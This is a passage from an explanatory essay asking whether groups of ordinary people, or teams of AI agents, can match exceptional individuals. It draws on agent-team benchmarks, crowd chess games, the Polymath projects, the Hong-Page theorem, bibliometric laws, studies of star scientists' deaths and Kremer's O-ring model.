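|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while a second searched company filings and a third examined the business, and a coordinator combined the results. In Minecraft, the tasks involved in making an object have to be done in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, though looking it up takes no time, and another to check the supplies,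 though every agent could see them. The team then used up its steps on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that additional agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But on a set of office tasks where a single agent succeeded 63% of the time, one type of team still did about 6% better. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models succeed alone on more of these tasks, which leaves less for a team to add, but people also give them longer jobs that may be easier to divide.

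The largest teams in that study had only four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams on building applications. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams, as coordination took up more of the work. But the team's total kept rising as it grew, so smaller teams used less text overall. Each agent can have less to do simply because more agents share the job.

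### Returns by kind of output

The effect of doubling the number of people depends on what they produce and how long you wait.

| Output | Period | Doubling the people multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a large open-source project | One week | About 1.1, by Scholtes's method |
| Commits in a small open-source project | Five days | Up to 2.5, but disputed |
| New ideas from research | One year | 1.15 if λ = 0.2, 1.68 if λ = 0.75 |
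| Wages in a Swedish city, through contact alone | Up to ten years | 2.04 to 2.07 |
| Output of a whole economy, through shared ideas | More than 50 years | Up to about 2.5 |

Returns to adding people fall most clearly when they have to coordinate on one product, and they fall in research too if λ is below 1. Returns can still rise for a whole economy, because a billion people can use an idea as easily as a thousand can. That gain takes decades, so a large population is a poor substitute for good organisation on a problem that has to be solved this year.

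## Can many ordinary minds match one exceptional mind?

Some problems, such as proving a theorem, need only one success. As in the calculation of person-equivalents, if N people each have an independent chance p and recognise a solution when they see it, the chance that they solve the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| One person's chance | People needed for even odds | People needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
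| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.01% | about 6,930 | about 46,000 |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Adding more people can make up for a very low chance of solving a problem, but not for a chance of zero, and an average success rate can include problems that no one can solve. If people succeed in 1% of their attempts at a set of problems, they may have a 2% chance at each problem in one half of the set and no chance at the rest. In that case, 69 people would solve about 38% of the set, and a billion people would solve only half.

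A larger group is also more likely to include somebody exceptional. If IQ follows a normal curve even at the extremes, the smartest of a thousand random people has an IQ of about 149 on average. The figure is 173 for a million people and 191 for a billion, so the second thousandfold increase adds 18 points, compared with 24 for the first.

If everyone with an IQ of at least 160 could solve a certain problem alone and nobody else could, about one person in 31,600 would qualify. A group of about 22,000 random people would then have an even chance of including someone who could solve it. Without anyone at that level, no number of people working separately would be enough. A random crowd can therefore succeed just because it contains an exceptional mind, but ordinary minds have to combine their work to match one.

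### Groups against their best member

In 1989 Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black compared students with their own teams on real course exams. Each student first answered multiple-choice and true/false questions alone. The team then answered the same questions together, and both scores counted towards the grade. Of the 222 teams, 215 scored higher than their best member.

Scott Tindale and James Larson objected in 1992 that total scores hide how the teams beat their best members. Suppose a test has ten questions. Ann knows the answers to questions 1 to 7, Bob to questions 4 to 9, and Cara to questions 1, 2 and 8. If they score 8 together, they beat Ann, their best member, who scored 7. But between them they knew nine answers, so the group missed at least one question that a member could have answered alone.

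A team meets the "truth wins" standard if it gets every question that at least one member got right alone. Tindale and Larson compared answers question by question and found that teams never met it, so the teams had what Steiner called process losses. Mark Stasson and Scott Bradshaw also found in 1995 that groups beat their best member on total scores but not on individual questions. The teams still did better than any one student because their members knew different things, and there was little sign that they worked out answers none of them had.

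Letters-to-numbers problems are a stricter test, because nobody knows the answer at the start. The letters A to J each stand for a different digit, and the aim is to work out the whole code in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the solver proposes a sum such as A + B and gets the answer in letters. If the answer is CD, C must be 1, because two different digits can't add up to more than 17.

Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues compared groups of three, four and five with the same number of people working separately. According to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, groups of each size did better than the best of the individuals they were compared with. The groups also used more sophisticated equations. The Psychologist reports that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*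 (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best of three individuals, on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ describes the best of several people working separately, so these groups gained something from working together.

Groups do less well when a member can't prove that an answer is right. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and four separate individuals tried to infer a hidden rule from examples. The groups proposed correct rules about as often as the second-best individual, but did as well as the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had already disproved. This makes sense because one counterexample can show that a rule is wrong, but a member with the right rule can't prove it when other rules also fit the examples. *The more the merrier?* similarly concludes that larger groups may not help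 with complex problems whose answers are hard to prove.

### Chess champions against the World

In 1999 more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played one game of chess, hosted by Microsoft, against Garry Kasparov, the strongest player in the world. The World Team had 18 hours to vote on each move and played whichever move got the most votes. It also had an online forum and four official advisers, all teenagers and much weaker players than Kasparov. He won after 62 moves over four months, and said he had never put as much effort into a game.

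The vote alone can't explain how well the World played. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Nielsen (2007) reports that more than 5,000 people voted on a typical move, and that on one occasion 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten an internet team in 1996. The 1999 World Team was much better organised, mostly thanks to one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She collected the best ideas from the forum and from stronger players, and published them as a tree of possible moves and replies, so people didn't waste time on lines others had already refuted.

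From move 10 to move 50, the World played Krush's recommendation every time, though some of the votes were very close. On move 26, when the other three advisers all preferred a different move, hers won by 42.61% to 42.14%. Kasparov claimed he was really playing against her management team. Krush disagreed and stressed how much other people had contributed. The record partly supports her, since on move 19 forum members found a flaw in a strong Russian chess club's analysis, and the World rejected the club's advice.

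The World eventually lost a drawn position by relying on one coordinator. On move 54, Krush and others on the forum recommended giving up a pawn, while the other three advisers suggested two different queen moves. Computer tables that cover every continuation have since shown that both queen moves would have held the draw and that the pawn sacrifice lost.

Nielsen thinks the World team was stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. That is possible, but the conditions were unusual. Both sides had far more time than in a tournament, several grandmasters helped the World, and Kasparov read the team's forum during the game. For much of the game, the World's analysis came from a handful of strong players and dozens of amateurs using chess programs.

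In 2024 Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a team of nearly 70,000 people on Chess.com. A year later the website arranged for a team to play Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, with the back-row pieces arranged randomly so that neither side could rely on memorised openings. Chess.com predicted when it announced the game that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win, but it ended in a draw after six and a half weeks.

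TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves. That is about 16,000 votes per move, so only about one member in nine voted on a typical move. Five coaches posted advice, but only one was a full grandmaster.

On move five, about 35% of the World's voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece, and the better move won by only 700 votes. *Magnus Vs. The World Update* (2025) reports that the bishop move led until discussion among the team turned the vote around. Without that discussion, the World would probably have been losing from then on. Carlsen said that after the opening "they didn't give me a single chance".

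Chess programs were much stronger than Carlsen by 2025. A few members could have made a large difference by consulting one and arguing for its moves. Nobody has shown that this happened, but one game isn't enough to rule it out.

We can roughly estimate an Elo rating for these teams. Counting a draw as half a win, they scored half a point in four games against Karpov, Kasparov, Anand and Carlsen. Under the Elo formula, that is the expected score for a player rated about 340 points below their opponents. If the champions averaged about 2,800, the teams played at about 2,460, a typical rating for an international master (the title below grandmaster). One more draw would have cut the gap to about 190 points, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a couple of hundred points. Even with that error, the teams would rank far above an average voter and below their strongest helpers.

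### The first Polymath project

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medalist, asked whether readers of his blog could solve a hard mathematical problem together by posting comments. He wanted a problem that didn't naturally split into many separate tasks. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* quotes him as writing that "the hard thought would be done by a sort of super-mathematician" whose brain was spread across many people. He asked participants to post one idea at a time, even if half-baked, and not to do long calculations alone.

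Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which is about tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. For a given number of squares along each side, if the board has enough dimensions, any 1% of its squares must include a complete line. The same is true for any other fixed percentage. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof used advanced tools from other fields. Gowers hoped to find a more elementary proof of an important special case.

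The group proved the whole theorem in 37 days. Nielsen said in his talk *Reinventing discovery* that 27 people contributed 800 comments, totalling 170,000 words. Gowers said that working this way was to normal research as driving a car is to pushing it. Mathematicians usually spend weeks on ideas that fail. In the group, if an idea looked promising to one expert but hopeless to another, the second could say so at once.

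The Polymath project was less of a mass collaboration than Gowers had hoped. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, six professional mathematicians did most of the work, including Terence Tao, who is also a Fields medallist. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, quotes Gowers as saying that the contributors settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Nielsen adds that another mathematician, Tim Austin, soon released his own proof and cited the project as crucial to it, so one expert could finish the job alone once he had the group's partial results.

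Contributions to later projects were just as unequal. In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021), Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues studied five Polymath projects that led to published papers and had 57 to 199 contributors each. In four of them, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts. In the fifth, the most active 20% wrote that share.

Gargiulo and colleagues also found that the number of posts per day grew faster than the number of people taking part that day, with an exponent of 1.46, so twice as many participants went with about 2.75 times as many posts. This comparison has the same weakness as counting active developers in open-source software, because an exciting discovery can both bring in more people and make everyone write more. More posts also don't necessarily mean more progress.

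Their evidence on new ideas is more favourable to the occasional contributors. They counted a post as innovative if its mathematical terms differed from those in recent posts and later posts reused them. The most active members produced more innovative posts than expected in three projects, including the first. In one project the next most active group did so, and in another the least active members did. The measure doesn't show whether an idea was correct, but the results fit those of Cranshaw and Kittur (2011). *The polymath project* found that a few people wrote most of the content, yet nearly everyone added something influential.

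Polymath is good evidence that exceptional people can work faster together, with useful help from others, but poor evidence that ordinary people could have succeeded without them. Its successes are also not typical, since fewer than half of the sixteen projects begun by 2021 had led to a published paper.

### The Hong-Page theorem

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem in 2004 that people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a problem has many possible solutions, each with a value. A solver starts from one solution, improves it as far as he or she can, and then gets stuck. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes how a group works in this model. Whenever one solver gets stuck, another tries to improve the result, and the group stops when nobody can. The theorem needs several assumptions:

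- Everyone agrees on the value of each solution, and nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the population can improve it.
- One type of solver is better on average than all the others.
- The population contains an unlimited supply of each type.

Suppose the n best solvers are selected from a large pool drawn from this population. According to the theorem, if n and the pool are large enough, n solvers chosen at random will do better than the n best.

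For example, suppose a machine has four possible designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ana can turn either of the two worst designs into the best one, but she can't see how to improve the one worth 3. Ben can improve only the one worth 3, which he turns into the best one. If they start from each design equally often, Ana ends up with 3.75 points on average and Ben with 2.75. Half the population is exactly like Ana and half is exactly like Ben.

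The three best people in a large pool are all Anas, who get stuck in the same place and average 3.75 points. Three random people average 3.81, because 75% of such groups include both types, and a mixed group always finds the best design. Two random people average only 3.63, so a random group doesn't beat the best people when it is very small. A group of Bens never averages more than 2.75, however large it is.

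In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem has very little content, because the "best" group consists of copies of one person and the random group contains every type. In the example, if you could hire only one person of each type, the two best people would be Ana and Ben, and there would no longer be two different groups to compare. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) agrees with her and rejects Page's reply. It changes the assumptions to make what it considers a fair comparison, and derives the opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity".

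The objection about copies doesn't apply to Hong and Page's computer experiment, because its problem solvers were all different. Hong and Page placed 2,000 solutions with random values around a circle. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a better solution. As a group, the ten best solvers scored slightly lower than ten random ones, about 92.6 against 94.5 out of 100. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they often got stuck in the same places.

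Thompson thought this result showed the well-known benefits of random search, not of diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain it, and that choosing people at random is just one way to get a diverse group.

A more serious limitation is that the values around the circle are random, so finding one good solution doesn't help you find another, and nobody can be an expert on the problem in the usual sense. In another 2019 paper, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues made neighbouring solutions more alike, and found that groups of the best solvers could then win. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* likewise says that random groups tend to be more diverse than expert groups if the problem is irregular enough and there are many ways to search it. Engineering and medicine have far more structure than a circle of random numbers, which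 is why training helps.

Experiments with people also give mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

The theorem also assumes that somebody can always improve on any imperfect solution. This excludes the hardest case for ordinary minds, in which only an exceptional person could make the next improvement. A diverse group without such a person would be stuck there permanently.

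### Three conditions for combining ordinary minds

A group's ability to replace an exceptional person seems to depend on whether the task can be divided, and whether people can recognise a good answer and pass on partial results. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and an ordinary person has a 1% chance of finding each one.

| Who tries | Chance of completing the proof |
|---|---|
| One ordinary person | 1 in 100 billion billion |
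| 500 ordinary people who can't pass on a step | 1 in 200 million billion |
| 500 who pass on steps but pick among the proposals at random | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| 500 who recognise each correct step and pass it on | 94% |
| One exceptional person with an 80% chance at each step | 11% |

The 500 people easily beat the exceptional person, but only if they can recognise a correct step and pass it on. If the proof had an eleventh step that no ordinary person could find, their chance would fall to zero, while the exceptional person's would fall only to 9%.

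The real cases are less clear-cut, but they fit this pattern fairly well:

| Case | Does the task divide? | Can people recognise a good answer? | Can they pass on partial results? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course exams | Yes, by question | Often | Yes | Beat the best member |
| Letters-to-numbers | Partly | Yes, by logic | Yes | Beat the best of several individuals |
| Hidden rules | Hardly | Only wrong answers | Yes | Matched the second-best individual |
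| Votes on Raven's puzzles | Yes, by puzzle | Members never compare answers | No | Usually below the best member |
| Chess in 1999 and 2025 | Partly, by line of play | Sometimes | Yes, by discussion | One loss, one draw |
| First Polymath project | Partly | Yes, by proof | Yes | Solved, mostly by six experts |

Passing on results can also do harm if it makes everyone continue from the same poor start. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared people who worked one after another, each building on the last solution, with people who worked separately and submitted the best result. Which method did better depended on how complex the problem was and how freely each person could change the solution.

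In none of these cases did ordinary people compete alone against an exceptional person. The student groups competed against their own best members, the chess teams had grandmasters to help them, and Polymath had two Fields medallists. The forecasting tournaments come closer, and a small elite beat much larger ordinary crowds in them, but nobody can tell in advance which forecasts are correct. A fairer test of ordinary minds would give a few thousand people of average ability several months to work on a problem with checkable steps that one exceptional person had already solved without revealing the solution.

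## How much of science depends on a few exceptional people?

Six professional mathematicians did most of the work in the first Polymath project. Output is similarly uneven across science as a whole, where most people who publish at all publish very few papers and a handful publish hundreds. Somebody else might have done that handful's work a little later, so we can't conclude from this imbalance that progress depends on them.

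### Lotka's law and Price's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 chemists in an index covering the years 1907 to 1916, crediting each paper only to its senior author. The number of chemists with n papers fell roughly as 1/n², which gives

share of authors with n papers = 0.608 / n²

The constant is 6/π², which makes the shares add up to 100%. About 61% of authors should therefore publish one paper, 15% two, 7% three, and about 6% ten or more.

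Lotka found the exponent by fitting a straight line to plotted logarithms, a method statisticians now consider unreliable, according to *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016). Smolinsky refitted the same data with better methods in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (2015). The law fits ordinary authors fairly well, since about 58% of the chemists had published once, but it fits the most prolific authors badly, implying that about 42 chemists had 100 papers or more. A curve that falls faster at high numbers of papers fits significantly better and implies about five.

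The exponent also differs between fields. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) estimates it at 2.84 for research on artificial intelligence, so about 81% of authors publish only once. *Lotka's Law and Authorship Distribution in Coronary Artery Disease Research* (2021) reports that Lotka's law failed the statistical test for South African research on heart disease, even with an exponent of 2.54 fitted to the data.

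In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of the papers in a field come from a small group of authors, whose number is the square root of the total. That would be 10 people in a field of 100 authors, and 1,000 people, or 0.1%, in a field of a million.

*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) notes that Price's law can be derived from Lotka's. If the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², the number of papers they write is proportional to n · 1/n², or 1/n. Authors with 10 to 100 papers then write about as many papers in total as authors with 100 to 1,000. On a scale where every tenfold increase in papers per author has the same length, the top √N of N authors take up the upper half, so they write half the papers.

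This works only if the pattern holds all the way up to the most prolific authors. Among Lotka's chemists, someone would have needed to write about 4,200 papers in ten years, but the actual record was 346. On Smolinsky's better-fitting curve, the top 83 chemists (the square root of 6,891) wrote about a fifth of the papers, and the top 600 or so, 9% of the total, wrote half. Output was still very concentrated, but much less so than under Price's law.

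### Credit, loss and delay

A person's share of the credit for science, the loss if that person had never worked, and the delay until someone else succeeded are three different things. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office. Bell got nearly all the credit, but the telephone might not have come much later without him. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until 1900, when other botanists reached similar results. Mendel deservedly gets the credit for founding genetics, but the subject might have started at about the same time without his work.

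Suppose a discovery is worth $10 million a year once made, and each of k other teams has a chance r of making it in any given year. Without the first discoverer, the average delay is about 1/(k · r) years.

| Other teams | Chance per team per year | Average delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 6 months | $5 million |
| 4 | 5% | 5 years | $50 million |
| 1 | 5% | 20 years | $200 million |
| 0 | none | forever | no limit |

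The first discoverer would get the same credit in every row. Delays also add up when one person takes several successive steps. If each of five steps would have taken two years longer without her, the fifth would have come ten years later.

A scientist's effect on other people matters too. She may help her colleagues, but she may also occupy a job, a grant or a research topic that somebody else would have used well. The full loss is

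loss = her own work + the help she gives others − what others would have done in her place

The number of papers with her name on them measures only the first of these, and not very accurately. In the life sciences, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory and the first author is usually the junior researcher who did the work, so a star's publications are partly the work of others in her laboratory.

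Credit is unreliable in other ways. Stigler's law of eponymy states, with some exaggeration, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. *Decades of Jurimetrics* (2020) gives several examples, including the Cauchy distribution, which Siméon Denis Poisson published 29 years before Augustin-Louis Cauchy touched on it. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that when two scientists do equally good work, the one who is already famous gets more recognition. He called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew.

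Research funding can follow the same pattern. In 2018 Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups had almost identical review scores, but over the next eight years the winners collected more than twice as much funding. Luck also affects when success comes. Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. They also found stable differences between scientists, so luck isn't the whole explanation.

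### Simultaneous discoveries

The argument that science would be delayed only briefly without its exceptional people rests mainly on discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such discoveries, including calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace). They argued that inventions become nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge.

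Merton reported in 1961 that he and Elinor Barber had examined in detail 264 discoveries that were each made separately by more than one person, including two made by nine. He concluded that it is normal for a discovery to have several discoverers, and that many appear to have only one because everybody else stops working on a problem once someone has published the answer.

Merton still thought that geniuses were important. He looked at about 400 of the Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin's papers and found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made. Kelvin had matched the work of 30 other scientists on these discoveries, although they were far from average, since they included Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Rayleigh.

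Historians object that people who compile such lists choose the cases after the fact, and anyone looking for matches will find them. Nobody has a comparable list of discoveries with only one discoverer, so we can't use the 148 and the 264 to estimate what share of all discoveries were multiple. It is also easy to exaggerate how similar two discoveries were. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley both isolated oxygen, but Antoine Lavoisier worked out what it did in burning. Wallace had the idea of natural selection without the twenty years of evidence that Darwin had collected. If every discovery with a single discoverer counts as an interrupted multiple, no historical case could prove Merton wrong.

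Price showed that Merton's figures could arise even if discoveries were not inevitable. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random.

| People who make the same discovery | Merton's cases | Apples, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

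The match is good except in the last row. If science works like this, 58% of the discoveries made have only one discoverer, and 37% of those within reach are not made for the time being. These percentages are only an illustration, because Price chose the number of apples to suit the data and real scientists don't search blindly. But they show that hundreds of simultaneous discoveries can occur even if the typical discoverer has no rival close behind.

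### When a star scientist dies

Economists have looked for events that remove a scientist for reasons unrelated to the state of the field. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; journal version 2010) used sudden deaths. The researchers started with about 10,000 elite American life scientists, roughly the top 5%, identified by their funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 112 died unexpectedly while still active, at an average age of 57. The researchers followed the stars' coauthors at medical schools, 5,267 pairs in all, and compared them with similar scientists whose famous coauthors had lived.

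After a star's death, the coauthors' output, weighted by journal prominence, fell by 5% to 8%. The fall took three or four years to become statistically significant, and their output never recovered. Stars had an average of 47 coauthors, so the combined loss equals the entire output of two to four people, in addition to the star's own.

The details suggest that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost 12%, while those who had appeared with the star only in the middle of a long list of authors seem to have lost nothing. Coauthors lost more if the star's work was highly cited, but not if the star had controlled a lot of grant money. Working at the same institution as the star made no difference.

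*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole research topics instead of individual coauthors. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. The study covered 452 stars, including some who had died after a long illness. The researchers used a computer program to find the papers most similar to each star's recent work, then compared these small fields with similar ones whose stars had survived.

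| Papers in the field | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| Total, without the star's own papers | +5.2%, but compatible with no change |

After five years, the newcomers' additional papers had fully made up for the collaborators' lost ones. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the main topics of the star's field, but cited more recent research and mostly didn't build on the star's work. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure, especially a very accomplished one.

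The two studies are compatible. In both, the star's collaborators publish less. The second also finds that other researchers move in, so the field loses much less than the star's circle does, and may lose nothing. But the totals leave out the star's own papers, and the star would have kept publishing for some years. The newcomers also gave up other work, and the fields they left may have suffered. A small field can therefore replace its leader without much loss, but we can't conclude that science as a whole is just as productive without its stars.

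### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities in 1933. By the end of 1934, between 13% and 18% of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, had lost their posts. Some departments lost more than half of their staff and others lost nobody, for reasons largely unrelated to how their research was going.

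The economist Fabian Waldinger used these differences to estimate how much the dismissed scientists had helped the people who stayed. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* recounts that doctoral students suffered when they lost eminent supervisors, but colleagues in the same department were no less productive than before. In an early version of his work on colleagues, though, Waldinger estimated that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The deaths of the American stars likewise affected their collaborators but not people who had only worked in the same place.

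The departments themselves took much longer to recover. In 2016 Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. A department's output fell about four times as much from losing 10% of its scientists as from losing 10% of its buildings. Only the loss of scientists still had an effect decades later.

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so Germany's loss wasn't the world's. In 2014 Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American inventors' patents rose by 31% in the areas of chemistry where German Jewish émigrés worked. Much of the increase came from new people entering those areas, so the émigrés did more than move their own output from one country to another.

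### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

The collapse of the Soviet Union was almost the reverse experiment, since it added exceptional people to a field. For decades before it, Soviet mathematicians had very little contact with the West. Officials opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad, so the two sides specialised in different areas. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

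More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse of the Soviet Union. In Borjas and Doran's data, 336 of them went to the United States, where there were about 29,000 active mathematicians. From 1992 to 2008, these immigrants published an average of 27 papers each, while the Americans published about 7. The immigrants were about 1% of the combined group but wrote about 4% of its papers.

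Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians who had worked on the same topics as the Soviets with those who hadn't. They estimated that a mathematician whose mix of topics perfectly matched the Soviet mix would have published 2.2 fewer papers over the period, a loss of about a third of the average. Among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap, the number of papers in the top 10% by citations fell by about a fifth. Those who wrote papers with the newcomers avoided this decline but didn't produce more highly cited papers than before. Many young mathematicians whose topics overlapped stopped publishing.

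The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the ones the Americans no longer wrote, and total output hardly rose, probably because the number of jobs didn't increase. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and Harvard's president, Derek Bok, asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, but all of them refused.

This is strong evidence that a field with a fixed number of positions can absorb exceptional people without publishing more. It is weaker evidence that they add nothing to knowledge, because journals also have limited space and readers limited time. If a better theorem replaces a worse one, the number of papers stays the same while mathematics improves. The chemists who fled Germany may have had a different effect because an additional patent doesn't require a vacancy in a university department.

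### Mathematical Olympiad medallists

In any study of established stars, it is hard to separate their ability from the advantages of fame. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, avoided this problem by starting with teenagers. They traced the careers of 4,710 people who had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Participants attempt six difficult problems worth up to seven points each, for a maximum score of 42.

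Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of getting a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. By these figures, somebody who scored 35 would have about 60% more publications and more than twice as many citations as somebody with the average score of 16. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments. That ratio is based on very few people, because only about ten of the 4,710 participants had won the medal.

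These results suggest that achievement varies widely even among people who are all exceptionally good at mathematics. They don't show why, since a high score reflects training as well as talent, and winning a medal might itself bring opportunities.

Participants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from high-income countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that if participants from low-income countries had been as productive as those from high-income countries, the whole group would have published 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. They add that other mathematicians can't easily replace this lost work.

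That last claim matters most for judging the value of exceptional people, but the data can't test it. They show what the participants published, but not which of their theorems someone else would have proved, or how much later. Judging by the Soviet episode, some of the additional 10% would probably have replaced other people's papers unless universities also created more jobs.

### The Ortega hypothesis

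The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of astoundingly mediocre people. The idea that great discoveries rest on a mass of modest contributions is therefore called the Ortega hypothesis. The rival hypothesis is named after Newton, who said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, used reference lists to test Ortega's view against Newton's. They ranked papers published in 2003, including almost 250,000 in the life sciences, by citations over the next five years, and ranked the papers in their reference lists the same way. They reasoned that the most cited papers should cite middling work as often as other papers do if Ortega was right, but should cite more top work than other papers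 do if Newton was right.

In all four areas the researchers studied, the most cited 1% of papers referred to other top papers more often than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences. Because authors may cite whatever is already famous, the researchers repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how successful they would be. The results were almost the same.

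Bornmann and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports Newton, and that it may make sense to concentrate research money on the best scientists, at least in the life and health sciences. I think this goes too far. In those two areas, a little over 20% of all references went to papers in the top 1%. That is a large share for so few papers, but nearly 80% went to the rest. In the social sciences, the top 1% received less than 10%. Even if the best papers rely more on top work than other papers do, they could still be impossible without the middling work they also cite. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether the scientists who wrote the top papers could have succeeded with only top papers to read.

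Citations also miss much of what Ortega had in mind. Reference lists rarely include the technicians who keep instruments working, the people who collect samples or those who teach the next generation. A failed experiment can save another laboratory a year of work without being cited. Scientists also stop citing a result once everyone takes it for granted. In addition, the database covered only 3% of the references in the social sciences.

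A more direct test is to look at what happens when ordinary researchers die. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang suspected that these deaths would have a much smaller effect than the deaths of stars, because coauthors lost more when the star was highly cited. But in 2018 Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied American inventors who had died before the age of 60, most of whom were not stars. Eight years later, their co-inventors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than similar inventors whose partners had lived. The fall for coauthors of star scientists was smaller, at 5% to 8%. Patents and papers aren't directly comparable, and inventors often work in small teams, so each partner matters more. Still, a fall in output after a death doesn't prove that the person was exceptional, because people who work well together are hard to replace even if their abilities are fairly ordinary.

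## Does a country's prosperity depend on its average ability or its top?

One theory of national income assumes that workers depend on one another's work, and implies that a country prospers when ordinary workers make few mistakes. Inventors depend on each other in this way, which is partly why they produce less after a partner dies. On a rival view, prosperity depends more on a small educated group that invents new techniques or imports them.

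### Kremer's O-ring model

One failed seal, called an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although its thousands of other parts worked. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, treats production in general this way. A product needs n tasks, and the worker on task i preserves a share qᵢ of its value. Leaving out capital, a team produces

output = n · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

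where B is the output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Because the qualities multiply, small differences in skill add up to large differences in output.

| Team of ten | Share of full value |
|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Nine at 0.95 and one perfect worker | 0.63 |
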